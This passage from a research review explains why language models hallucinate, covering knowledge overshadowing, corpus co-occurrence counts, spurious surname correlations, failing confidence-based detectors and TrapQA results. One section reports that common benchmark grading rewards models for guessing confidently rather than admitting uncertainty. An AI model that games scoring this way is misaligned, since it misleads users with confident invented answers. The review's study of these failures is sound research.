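After models were trained on direct statements, their answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers, while their answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of layers, nearest the input. After training on indirect passages, their answers to both kinds of question depended on the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models store associations mainly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

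In a further test, however, the researchers allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change during training, and the model still learned simple answers but did no better on most of the harder questions. They suggest that the lower layers had learned the associations instead. So ordinary fine-tuning puts the two kinds of knowledge in different layers, but a model can store associations elsewhere if the usual layers can't change.

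The first remedy was to rewrite the training text. Zhang and colleagues took facts recently added to Wikipedia and expressed them indirectly, using the same kind of passage as for the invented cities. After training on these passages, LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 74.6% of questions that combine several facts, compared with 61.3% after training on the original statements. The 70B model answered 85.7% and 77.9% correctly, respectively. Both versions of the text gave nearly perfect results on single facts. Applying this to ordinary documents would be harder, because a person or program would have to identify the facts and rewrite them.

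The second remedy, active forgetting, works on ordinary text and has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the text as usual.
2. Restore the upper two-thirds of its layers to their values before fine-tuning, and keep the changes in the lowest third.
3. Fine-tune the whole model again on the same text.

After the first step, the associations alone predict the training text almost perfectly, so the loss is low and further training teaches the model little else. Restoring the upper layers removes many of those associations and raises the loss, and the lower layers can then learn more of the facts.

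| Test (LLaMA 3 8B) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, multiple choice | 58.2% | 71.3% |
| Invented facts, two combined | 38.8% | 51.2% |
| Recent Wikipedia facts, several combined | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| Wikipedia articles, several facts combined | 30.9% | 33.0% |

The gains were much smaller on real text than on invented facts. In the tests of combined facts that included both remedies, active forgetting helped less than rewriting. Zhang and colleagues applied both remedies only to models that had already completed pre-training, so they did not test whether either would work during pre-training.

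### Knowledge overshadowing

When a question contains a common condition and a rarer one, a language model sometimes answers as if only the common one were there. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of asking a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. The model named Yoshua Bengio, who is famous in machine learning but is not African, because "machine learning" had overshadowed "African".

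These errors differ from gaps in the model's knowledge mainly because the model may have learned the correct answer and still give the wrong one. According to Yuji Zhang and colleagues, the rarer condition only has to be much less common than the one it competes with, even if it is not rare in absolute terms.

To measure the effect, the researchers created pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different endings. They made one kind of statement more common than the other in the training data. The relative hallucination rate, R, compares how often the model gives the common ending in each case:

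R = (rate of the common ending after the rare condition) / (rate of the common ending after the common condition)

If a model gives the common ending to 90% of the prompts where that ending is correct and to 45% of those where it is wrong, R is 0.5.

Yuji Zhang and colleagues then trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so that they could control the frequencies exactly. They varied three quantities, one at a time:

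- Popularity, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Length, L, is the length of the shared words and the rare condition together, divided by the length of the rare condition. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the condition "singer" is one word out of seven, so L is 7.
- Size, S, is the number of parameters in the model, from 160 million to 13 billion.

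They report that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the relation is:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

The researchers fit the constants α and P₀ to the results. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so moving from 5:1 to 10:1 has the same effect as moving from 50:1 to 100:1.

The popularity effect fits the Norland example, where a rare clue did little to reduce the loss. Here, using the condition can reduce the average loss on the ending by up to 0.64 when the ratio is 2:1, but by only 0.06 when it is 100:1.

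Yuji Zhang and colleagues also give a bound on the model's error for common statements, which becomes tighter as P and L rise. The bound supports their view that the model generalises common patterns more readily, but it does not by itself predict errors about rare statements.

The researchers next used the relations from the random-token experiments to predict R in models fine-tuned on artificial facts written in ordinary language. The predictions were close, given how different the training texts were, with an average relative error of 8.0%. If the true rate were 50%, for example, a typical prediction would be off by four percentage points.

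But the relation can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm rises without limit, while R cannot exceed 1 unless the model gives the common ending more often where it is wrong than where it is right. The researchers also needed exact frequencies, which they say they cannot measure accurately in large collections of natural text. They did test OLMo, an open model, against its public corpus, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge. This supports the direction of the effect in real text but does not confirm the formula.

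The finding on size seems to conflict with the results of Kandpal and colleagues, who found that larger models answered more questions correctly. Both can be true if a larger model learns more facts overall but is more likely to ignore a rare condition when a common one competes with it. The size comparison also mixes several model families, which differ in more than their number of parameters.

The evidence from commercial models consists of individual cases. When the researchers described a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive, GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When they described the box in more detail, it answered 50%, which is the answer to the familiar version where the cat starts out alive. This matches the predicted effect of length, since "dead" was a smaller part of the longer prompt, but one example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

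The same work proposes a remedy, CoDA, that changes how the model chooses its words and requires no further training. The program removes words from the question one at a time and checks whether the predictions stay much the same. If they do, the model was probably ignoring the removed word. The program then favours answers that depend on that word, using the score:

score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question without the word)

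Suppose the model gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.40 when the question includes "African" and 0.50 when it doesn't. It gives an African researcher's name 0.10 with the word and 0.02 without it. "Bengio" then scores −0.22 and the African researcher scores 1.61, so the program selects the African researcher, even though the model gave that name a lower probability.

With CoDA, Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy rose from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about time from the researchers' own dataset. On NQ-Swap, which tests whether a model follows a supplied passage that conflicts with what it has memorised, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. The model still got nearly three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong.

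### Direct counts in newer corpora

Since 2024, researchers have been able to search much larger corpora with Infini-gram, an index that counts exact phrases in trillions of tokens within milliseconds. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *QuCo-RAG* to search the four trillion training tokens of OLMo-2, a family of open models. Their program identifies the pairs of names that the model links in each sentence. If a pair never appears within the same 1,000 tokens of the corpus, the program searches Wikipedia and prompts the model to rewrite the sentence.

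In one test, a model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It found the right director, Xawery Żuławski, but named his mother as "Anna Żuławski". Because the two names never appeared together in the corpus, the program searched for the director's mother, and the model corrected its answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers to 1,000 questions, most of which require combining facts.

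| Model | No search | Best competing method | Search guided by pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.1% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 33.3% | 37.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1% | 51.0% | 59.7% |

OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's training data, so Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus as a substitute. This choice has some support from Kandpal and colleagues, who found that the number of documents supporting each trivia answer was highly correlated across five corpora (0.87 to 0.97). The gains show that pair counts help decide when a model should look something up, but not that a missing pair caused the error. The program also searches when the question contains rare names, and searching can help for other reasons.

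If no document mentions both names in a claim, that is a useful warning, but a high count of such documents does not confirm the claim. Bell Labs and Google appear together in thousands of documents, so a program that checked only whether they shared a document would accept "Bell Labs is owned by Google". Min and colleagues also distinguish between names appearing together and evidence for a claim, and they leave the relation out of the main count because people can express it in so many ways.

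Direct searches have also found errors with no apparent basis in the corpus. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched public training text for the sources of several kinds of false output. For one model, up to about 72% of the non-existent software packages it recommended appeared in the corpora, so it could have picked up the names there. But when models made false claims linking two people, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. A strong association between the names is therefore a poor explanation for these claims, which look more like inventions made without evidence.

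These counts can be unreliable. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that an exact search misses a sentence reprinted with different punctuation, and that the index omits the last stage of OLMo-2's pre-training. A failed query can also look like a count of zero. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that counts for academic papers changed dramatically with the wording of the query, and concluded that they were an unreliable measure of how common a paper was. Whether pairs are counted in whole documents or shorter passages may matter less. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted pairs in the sequences that OLMo read during training, and got results very close to those from whole documents.

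*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared OLMo-2's predictions more directly with word counts in its training data. It tested which verb tense the model used with different years and built simple predictors from the counts. OLMo-2's predictions were closer to those of the count-based predictors than to random baselines. This suggests that associations still shape a modern open model's predictions, although choosing between "was" and "will be" is much simpler than recalling a fact.

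It remains unclear how often the leading commercial models give a more common association instead of a correct answer they have learned. Their developers keep the training data private, and the newest such model in the studies described here is GPT-5-chat. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare knowledge. That conclusion concerns missing evidence and does not establish how often learned answers are rejected.

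### When following the association is right

Words often occur together because a fact connects them, so a model that relies on how often words occur together will often be right. Kang and Choi tested this with a simple program that picks the object of the right type that appears with the subject in the most documents. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. *Counting Clues* (2025) reports that a simple probabilistic method based on counts of diagnoses and related medical concepts in web text can match a language model.

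GPT-J was not simply counting, despite the equal scores. Leaving ties aside, whenever Kang and Choi's program makes a mistake, the wrong answer has a higher count than the correct one. That was true of only 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, so the model must also have used other information, some of it misleading. Kang and Choi do warn that a test made up of common pairs can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A better test would include many facts for which the most frequent pair gives the wrong answer.

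Relying on the association between two names works best when the question asks about the relation that usually brings them together. Most documents that mention a film and its director together probably do so because she directed it, so the association is good evidence for that claim but poor evidence about who *produced* the film. The association also misleads when a question contains "not" or adds a condition, such as "African", that excludes the most common answer.

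The association is even less useful when a user asks whether a particular document supports a claim. If the document says only that a director attended a film's premiere, it does not support the claim that she directed the film, however many other documents say she did.

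## Experiments that vary a spurious correlation in the training data

GPT-J answered that Tim Mitchell was born in London instead of Detroit. London appears alongside him in more of the Pile's documents than Detroit does, but this doesn't prove that the higher count caused the error. London is a common birthplace that appears in documents about many different people, so a model that had learned nothing about Mitchell might give the same answer for almost anyone.

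A direct test would be to change the count, leave the rest of the corpus unchanged and retrain the model. Repeatedly retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers have instead adjusted for other influences statistically, or trained small models on invented data in which they set the strength of the correlation.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

For their study of masked models, Elazar and colleagues drew a diagram of the factors that could influence a prediction, such as the facts themselves, the counts in the corpus and the wording of the prompt. The diagram determines which factors to hold constant. To estimate the effect of being a subject's most frequent partner, the researchers held constant the number of sentences that mention both names. They sorted pairs into five groups by this number, from at most one sentence to more than 1,000. Within each group, they compared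 how often the model answered with the most frequent partner and how often with the runner-up:

effect = sum over groups of (group's share of all pairs) × (rate for most frequent partner − rate for runner-up)

As an invented example with only two groups, suppose that 30% of pairs are common and 70% are rare. Among common pairs, the model gives the most frequent partner 60% of the time and the runner-up 40%. Among rare pairs, the rates are 20% and 10%. The differences are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the adjusted effect is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10, or 13 points. Suppose also that half of the most frequent partners belong to the common group, but only a tenth of the runners-up do. A comparison that ignored the groups would give 40% against 13%, a gap of 27 points, and about half of that gap would come from the larger counts alone.

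The effect for BERT-base averaged 18.5 points but varied widely between relations. Elazar and colleagues also tested 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. In these models, the effect was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers, 2 points for birthplaces and almost zero for occupations.

The most frequent partner is often the correct answer, so the researchers also checked whether a model could appear to use the shortcut just by knowing the answers. A hypothetical model that always answers correctly had an effect of only 0.23 points, partly because the test includes prompts for which the most frequent partner is probably wrong. Untrained models with random parameters also scored close to zero.

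Models also favoured the object that appears most often with a particular wording, whatever the subject. This effect was 12.4 points in BERT-base and 16.6 points in a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves. In that RoBERTa model, the effect of favouring the object that appears most often with the subject was only 5.8 points, so which shortcut is stronger depends on the model.

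All these estimates still depend on the diagram including every relevant factor, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues describe as untestable.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided this assumption by creating the correlation themselves. They used the approach of Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained small models on invented biographies. The 2025 study's program generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city.

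The program also linked surnames to particular attributes, much as surnames ending in "kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. A number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, set the strength of the link. With probability ρ, the program gave a person the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise, it chose one at random from all the possible values. At ρ = 0, surname and attribute were unrelated, and at ρ = 0.9, about nine in ten people had the attribute assigned to their surname.

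The researchers divided the people as follows.

| People | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | Biographies in 50 wordings, and 30 questions with answers per person | Teaching the model facts and how to answer questions |
| Next 5,000 | Biographies in 50 wordings | Testing recall of known people |
| Remaining 10,000 | No biographies | Tests with unknown people |

Every biography is correct by definition, so false statements in the corpus cannot explain the models' errors. The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch. They also took SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and continued its pre-training on a mixture of web pages and the invented biographies.

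As ρ rose, the models more often gave people who did not exist the attribute assigned to their surname. Because Wang and colleagues changed only ρ, this is good evidence that the correlation caused the answers. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the questions and answers used in fine-tuning describe the same people and so contain the same correlation. Separating the two stages would require pre-training a model on correlated biographies and then fine-tuning it on questions and answers without the correlation.

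### Refusing to answer about unknown people

Developers can try to prevent invented answers through refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning set, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. They tested models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones. Both groups' names followed the same distribution, so a model could not identify the unknown people by an unusual surname.

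When the correlation was stronger, the models correctly answered fewer questions about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown people, and larger models did no better.

A more detailed test on one medium-sized model suggests that accuracy on known people fell because the model refused to answer, not because it replaced facts it had learned with the attribute assigned to the surname. When ρ was high, it gave almost no wrong answers about known people, and nearly all of the lost accuracy came from replying "I don't know" to questions it should have answered. It also stated attributes for people who were not in its training data.

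A plausible explanation is that the correlation makes it harder for the model to tell known and unknown people apart. Only a known person's name should make the model favor a particular city if surnames carry no information, but an unknown person's name does so too if surnames are informative. Refusal training then has a weaker signal to learn from, and the model both refuses some questions about known people and answers some about unknown people. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

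Training the medium-sized model to refuse questions about one attribute also did almost nothing to make it refuse questions about the others, even at ρ = 0. Refusal training may therefore have been weak in this experiment partly because of how the models learn to refuse, but that would not explain why it became less effective as ρ rose.

### Why a confidence check fails

Many methods for detecting hallucinations assume that a model is less certain when it invents an answer. One method compares several answers to the same question and measures how often they agree. Another measures entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely across possible answers.

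Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and the program links the surname Maslov to Samara. A user asks where Irina Vera Maslov was born, but she does not appear in the training data. If ρ = 0, the model's best prediction gives each city a probability of 0.01. If ρ = 0.9, it gives Samara 0.901, which is 0.9 plus a hundredth of the remaining 0.1. The table compares these cases with that of a known person, where the model gives the correct birthplace a probability of 0.99.

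| Person | Probability of top answer | Most frequent answer in ten attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ρ = 0 | 0.01 | Usually appears once or twice | 4.61 |
| Unknown, ρ = 0.9 | 0.90 | Appears about nine times | 0.78 |
| Known | 0.99 | Appears about ten times | 0.10 |

A program that accepts an answer when at least eight of ten attempts agree would reject the guess at ρ = 0 and usually accept it at ρ = 0.9. If the program always took the most probable city instead of sampling, the model would answer "Samara" all ten times.

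In this idealised example, a probability cut-off of 0.95 would still separate the known person from the unknown one. But a real model's confidence varies from person to person, so when the typical gap is only 0.09, the model can answer more confidently about many unknown people than about some known ones.

The model's confidence is reasonable, because if Irina Maslov were a real person from the same population, "Samara" would be right about 90% of the time. Elazar and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has never read where Enrico Fermi was born can sensibly guess Rome from his Italian name. The check fails because high confidence can come entirely from the surname, without the model having learned any fact about the person. The model would give an equally confident but wrong answer for the 10% of real people named Maslov who were born elsewhere.

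Wang and colleagues tested five detection methods on their own models, using questions about birthplaces. They took 2,000 people from the biographies and changed their middle names to create 2,000 people who did not exist. Each method had to separate the two sets using one of these signals:

- Perplexity is low when the model gives a high average probability to the words in its answer.
- Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability when it predicts a word.
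- Window entropy measures the same spread over short stretches of the answer.
- An attention score summarises how the model relates the words to one another internally.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers train to recognise hallucinations from the model's internal representations.

The researchers scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen factual answer. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0 but got sharply worse as ρ rose. The same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, for which the researchers used 2,000 people from the fine-tuning set and 2,000 random nonexistent people.

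The linear probe's decline is more surprising than the others, because a probe does not depend on the probabilities of the words in the answer. A model could internally distinguish people it knows from people it doesn't, even while answering questions about both with equal confidence. The probe's weaker results suggest that the correlation also affects the model's internal representations. They do not rule out a better detector, since a linear probe can find only simple patterns.

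### The form of a question as a cue

A model can also learn associations with the form of a sentence. Wang and colleagues added each person's profession to their data and, during fine-tuning, linked questions about it to one fixed wording. Without this link, perplexity separated hallucinations from factual answers almost perfectly. As the link became stronger, perplexity's performance collapsed, and most other detection methods also got worse.

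Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether grammar alone can have this effect on factual questions. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples drawn from Wikipedia facts. Each relation, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The wording was deliberately vague; one version for countries was "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]".

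After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the models for the object again, using either the relation's own pattern or one from an unrelated subject area. For example, they asked for a place's country using the pattern for genres. They also replaced words with synonyms, opposites or random words while keeping the grammar, and paraphrased the sentences to change the grammar. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned 13B model.

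| Version of the sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the usual pattern, the model gave the expected object as often when the researchers used words with the opposite meaning as when they used synonyms. It did much worse when they used a pattern from another area, even though the new sentence still described a general association. The drop for the training wording was 0.51 in the 1B model, 0.41 in the 7B and 0.54 in the 13B, so increasing the model's size did not remove it.

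The low score for random words limits this conclusion. If grammar alone had determined the answer, the model should have done well on any sentence with the usual pattern, but it scored only 0.13, so it must have needed some recognisable wording as well. The design also encourages a shortcut, because the vague sentences don't indicate whether they concern a country or a genre. That left grammar as one of the few clues to the kind of answer required, whereas an ordinary question usually names the relation. Because the researchers introduced the pattern through fine-tuning, the results show that models can learn such a cue, but not that they learned it in pre-training.

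### Overlapping Wikipedia articles

Nobody outside the companies can set ρ in the training data of a commercial model. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a similar pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked each question ten times to find the model's most frequent answer. They then used a language model to pick out the names and other key terms in the question and the answer, and compared the Wikipedia articles that contain them:

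J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

This measure, called Jaccard similarity (J), runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 40 articles mention a scientist, 100 mention a society and 20 mention both. Then 120 articles mention at least one of them, so J is 20/120, or about 0.17. If the scientist instead shared 20 articles with a city mentioned in 100,000, J would be about 0.0002. Unlike the raw document counts that Kang and Choi used for GPT-J, the measure therefore gives little weight to a pair when one of its terms is very common.

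The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by J score. In groups with greater overlap, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5 and answered more consistently across the ten attempts. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, the researchers could also use the five detection methods from the earlier experiment. All five methods became less accurate as overlap increased, and most did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

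One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model's answer was the Association for Computing Machinery. The term "computer scientist" had a J score of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the correct one. Adve's name also overlapped slightly more with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002). These scores are consistent with an association between a profession and its best-known society, but one example is not enough to establish that the association caused the error.

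This part of the study is observational, so it has the weakness that the invented biographies avoided. Overlap may track several things besides a spurious correlation:

- Real facts also bring names together, and a model may be confident about such pairs because it has learned the fact.
- Well-covered topics may have more overlap and also be more familiar to the model.
- The kind of answer matters. A year or a number may overlap little with the question's terms, and such questions may be harder for other reasons.
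- The measure uses the model's own answer. A model with no clear candidate may choose an unrelated name, so low confidence could produce low overlap instead of the reverse.

Wang and colleagues describe the models as more confident even when wrong, but their averages for confidence and consistency appear to cover all answers. If so, part of the rise could come from correct answers to easier questions. The decline in detection is stronger evidence, because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones within each group. But wrong answers in the highest group may be near misses that are hard to detect for other reasons. The results are consistent with the controlled experiment but do not measure how many of GPT-5's errors come from spurious correlations.

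### A theoretical explanation

Wang and colleagues also studied a simplified mathematical model in which detection by confidence fails. Each example is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In a region covering a proportion ρ of the sphere, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time. This region represents surnames that usually indicate a birthplace. Elsewhere, the labels are random, so a learner can only memorise them.

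The learner uses kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points. The size of the prediction serves as its confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination when this number falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers considered three kinds of learner:

- A learner that favours smooth predictions learns the regular pattern but fails to memorise the random labels. Its confidence approaches 0.98 throughout the predictable region and zero in the random one, whether or not it has seen the point before.
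- A learner that treats only almost identical points as similar memorises every example and predicts zero everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has learned nothing general.
- A learner that fits every training example *and* generalises well is the closest of the three to a language model. Its confidence about unseen points in the predictable region also approaches 0.98 as the number of examples grows.

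The figure of 0.98 is the average label in the predictable region (0.99 − 0.01). By the theorem for the third learner, any fixed threshold below 0.98 will eventually accept unseen points there, but the theorem does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1. Because this learner reproduces its training labels exactly, it has confidence 1 on examples it has seen, and a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them from unseen points. As in the Maslov example, the difference exists in ideal conditions but is too small to rely on in practice.

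The proof assumes that the training points are independent, distinct, and spread evenly over the sphere. It also assumes that the similarity between two points depends only on the difference between them and changes smoothly. The pattern to be learned must also be smooth, which requires a narrow buffer between the predictable and random regions. For the third learner, either the number of examples must grow in a particular relation to the number of dimensions, or the similarity measure must have a sharp spike that lets the learner memorise individual points.

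These results extend to neural networks only in the idealised limit where layers are extremely wide and training behaves like kernel regression, but Wang and colleagues found the same decline in small ordinary networks. The theorem explains why generalising and detecting unfamiliar cases can conflict, but it does not prove that every detector must fail on a language model.

### Errors that remain when the data are clean

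Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without spurious correlations. They compare generating a statement with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from an error-free corpus, and the other half are random errors. A language model can act as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly must also generate errors:

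error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The second term is usually small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. If a calibrated model misjudges 20% of statements about birthdays, at least 39% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

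Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because if a model consistently gave too much or too little probability to the statements it assigns high probability, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss. Kalai and Vempala had suggested that a well-calibrated model may need further training to stop it inventing the kinds of facts that tend to appear only once in the training data. A system can avoid hallucinating altogether, for example by looking up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

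This argument and Wang and colleagues' experiment describe opposite ends of the range of ρ. The birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument follow no pattern, which corresponds to ρ = 0. The model has nothing to base a guess on, so its guesses are usually wrong and often differ from one another. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. As ρ rises, guesses about real but unfamiliar people would become more accurate, but the remaining errors would be harder to notice because the model repeats them confidently.

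Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training does not remove guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know".

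They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. (The paper gives the deduction at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

The table shows this rule applied to the unknown Maslov, assuming she is a real person from the same population. An answer of "I don't know" always scores zero.

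| Grading rule | Expected score for guessing, ρ = 0 | Expected score for guessing, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction for errors | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| t = 0.75, deduct 3 points | −2.96 | 0.60 |
| t = 0.95, deduct 19 points | −18.80 | −0.98 |

Ordinary grading rewards both the random guess and the guess based on the surname. A confidence level of 0.75 discourages the random guess but still rewards the other, because the surname makes the model 90% confident. Raising the level to 0.95 discourages both, but the model would also have to withhold facts it has learned whenever its confidence in them is below 95%.

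## Errors on facts the model can state correctly

GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs, but Nokia does. The error doesn't show whether the model never learned the correct owner or learned it and failed to use it.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tries to tell these failures apart by asking models about the same fact in more than one way. The study introduces TrapQA, a set of 2,925 questions about scientists and 500 about everyday choices. The models answered without web search or other tools.

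### Two scientists and one decisive fact

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate Testing Reasoning Against Priors*, the project page for a study by Hu, Tong and colleagues, includes a question about a theoretical physicist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the Max Planck Medal and the Franklin Medal, but who did not formulate the theory of special relativity. Asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both chose Einstein.

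To write such questions, the researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, including their fields, awards and education. They removed the names, measured how similar the profiles were, and kept 2,958 of the closest pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists and added one fact that rules out only one of them. ChatGPT then checked the questions, and the researchers dropped 33 as invalid.

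They used each question in three ways. One question describes a physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the candidates are Edward Witten and Einstein:

- In the main test, the model sees the description and the two names.
- In the control, it also sees both scientists' full profiles.
- In two separate conversations, it answers a yes/no question, or probe, about each scientist: whether Einstein received the prize, and whether Witten did.

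If a model answers both probes correctly but still chooses Einstein, Hu and colleagues conclude that it had the relevant facts and did not apply them.

### Results by model and thinking setting

The researchers tested four models, each with less and more reasoning before the answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Both probes correct | Errors when both probes correct | Share of all errors made with both probes correct |
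|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90 | 0.17 | 76.34 | 18.99 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22 | 0.00 | 86.26 | 2.62 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23 | 3.38 | 59.52 | 34.46 | 55.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56 | 0.00 | 79.28 | 6.04 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50 | 0.00 | 97.13 | 2.01 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.15 | 0.00 | 97.74 | 2.59 | 80.43 |
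| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76 | 0.00 | 85.54 | 7.91 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26 | 0.00 | 87.04 | 6.25 | 53.00 |

The profiles almost eliminated the errors, which means the models could compare two people and handle words such as "never" when given the facts. They struggled when they had to recall the facts and apply them at the same time.

The last column depends partly on how often a model answered both probes correctly. Gemini did so on more than 97% of questions, so most of its errors were bound to fall in that group. Knowing both facts helped, but it didn't guarantee the right answer. In all eight settings, errors were less common when both probes were correct, but the size of the gap varied. With Claude at the low setting, the error rate was 19% when both probes were correct and 40% otherwise. With DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, the rates were 34% and 41%.

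More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the other models' because Gemini generated the questions, and Hu and colleagues advise against ranking it on these results.

### What two correct probes show

A model can easily get a yes/no probe right by guessing. Suppose it knows one of the two facts and guesses the other at even odds. It will get both probes right half the time and only one right the other half. Questions with a lucky guess should then be about as common as questions with exactly one correct probe, and the model should make similar numbers of errors on the two groups.

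Claude at the low setting made 424 errors with both probes correct and 266 with exactly one correct. Subtracting 266 from the 424 to account for lucky guesses leaves 158, or 23% of Claude's errors at this setting instead of 61%. The same calculation leaves 41 of Gemini's 73 errors at the low setting, but none for Claude at the high setting or for DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner. These figures are rough because models rarely guess at exactly even odds.

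The probes also test only the decisive fact, while the description contains several others. In one question, the candidates are Stephen Hawking and Freeman Dyson, and the person described won the Andrew Gemant Award but never the Templeton Prize. A model may correctly answer that Dyson won the Templeton Prize and Hawking did not, but wrongly answer that Hawking never won the Gemant Award. That second mistake could lead it to choose Dyson, and the error would then come from missing knowledge. Supplying the profiles would fix this error too, so the control cannot rule out this explanation, but probes for every detail in the description would.

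All eight settings missed the same ten questions. The researchers attribute this to associations that the models share, but mistakes in the profiles could also explain it. The answer key comes from the profiles, so a model given the profiles will match the key even where they are wrong.

A stricter test supports the broader claim that models often fail to state facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the article's text up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, a model had to say where the band Oasis played its first show and which famous band played its first show at that club.

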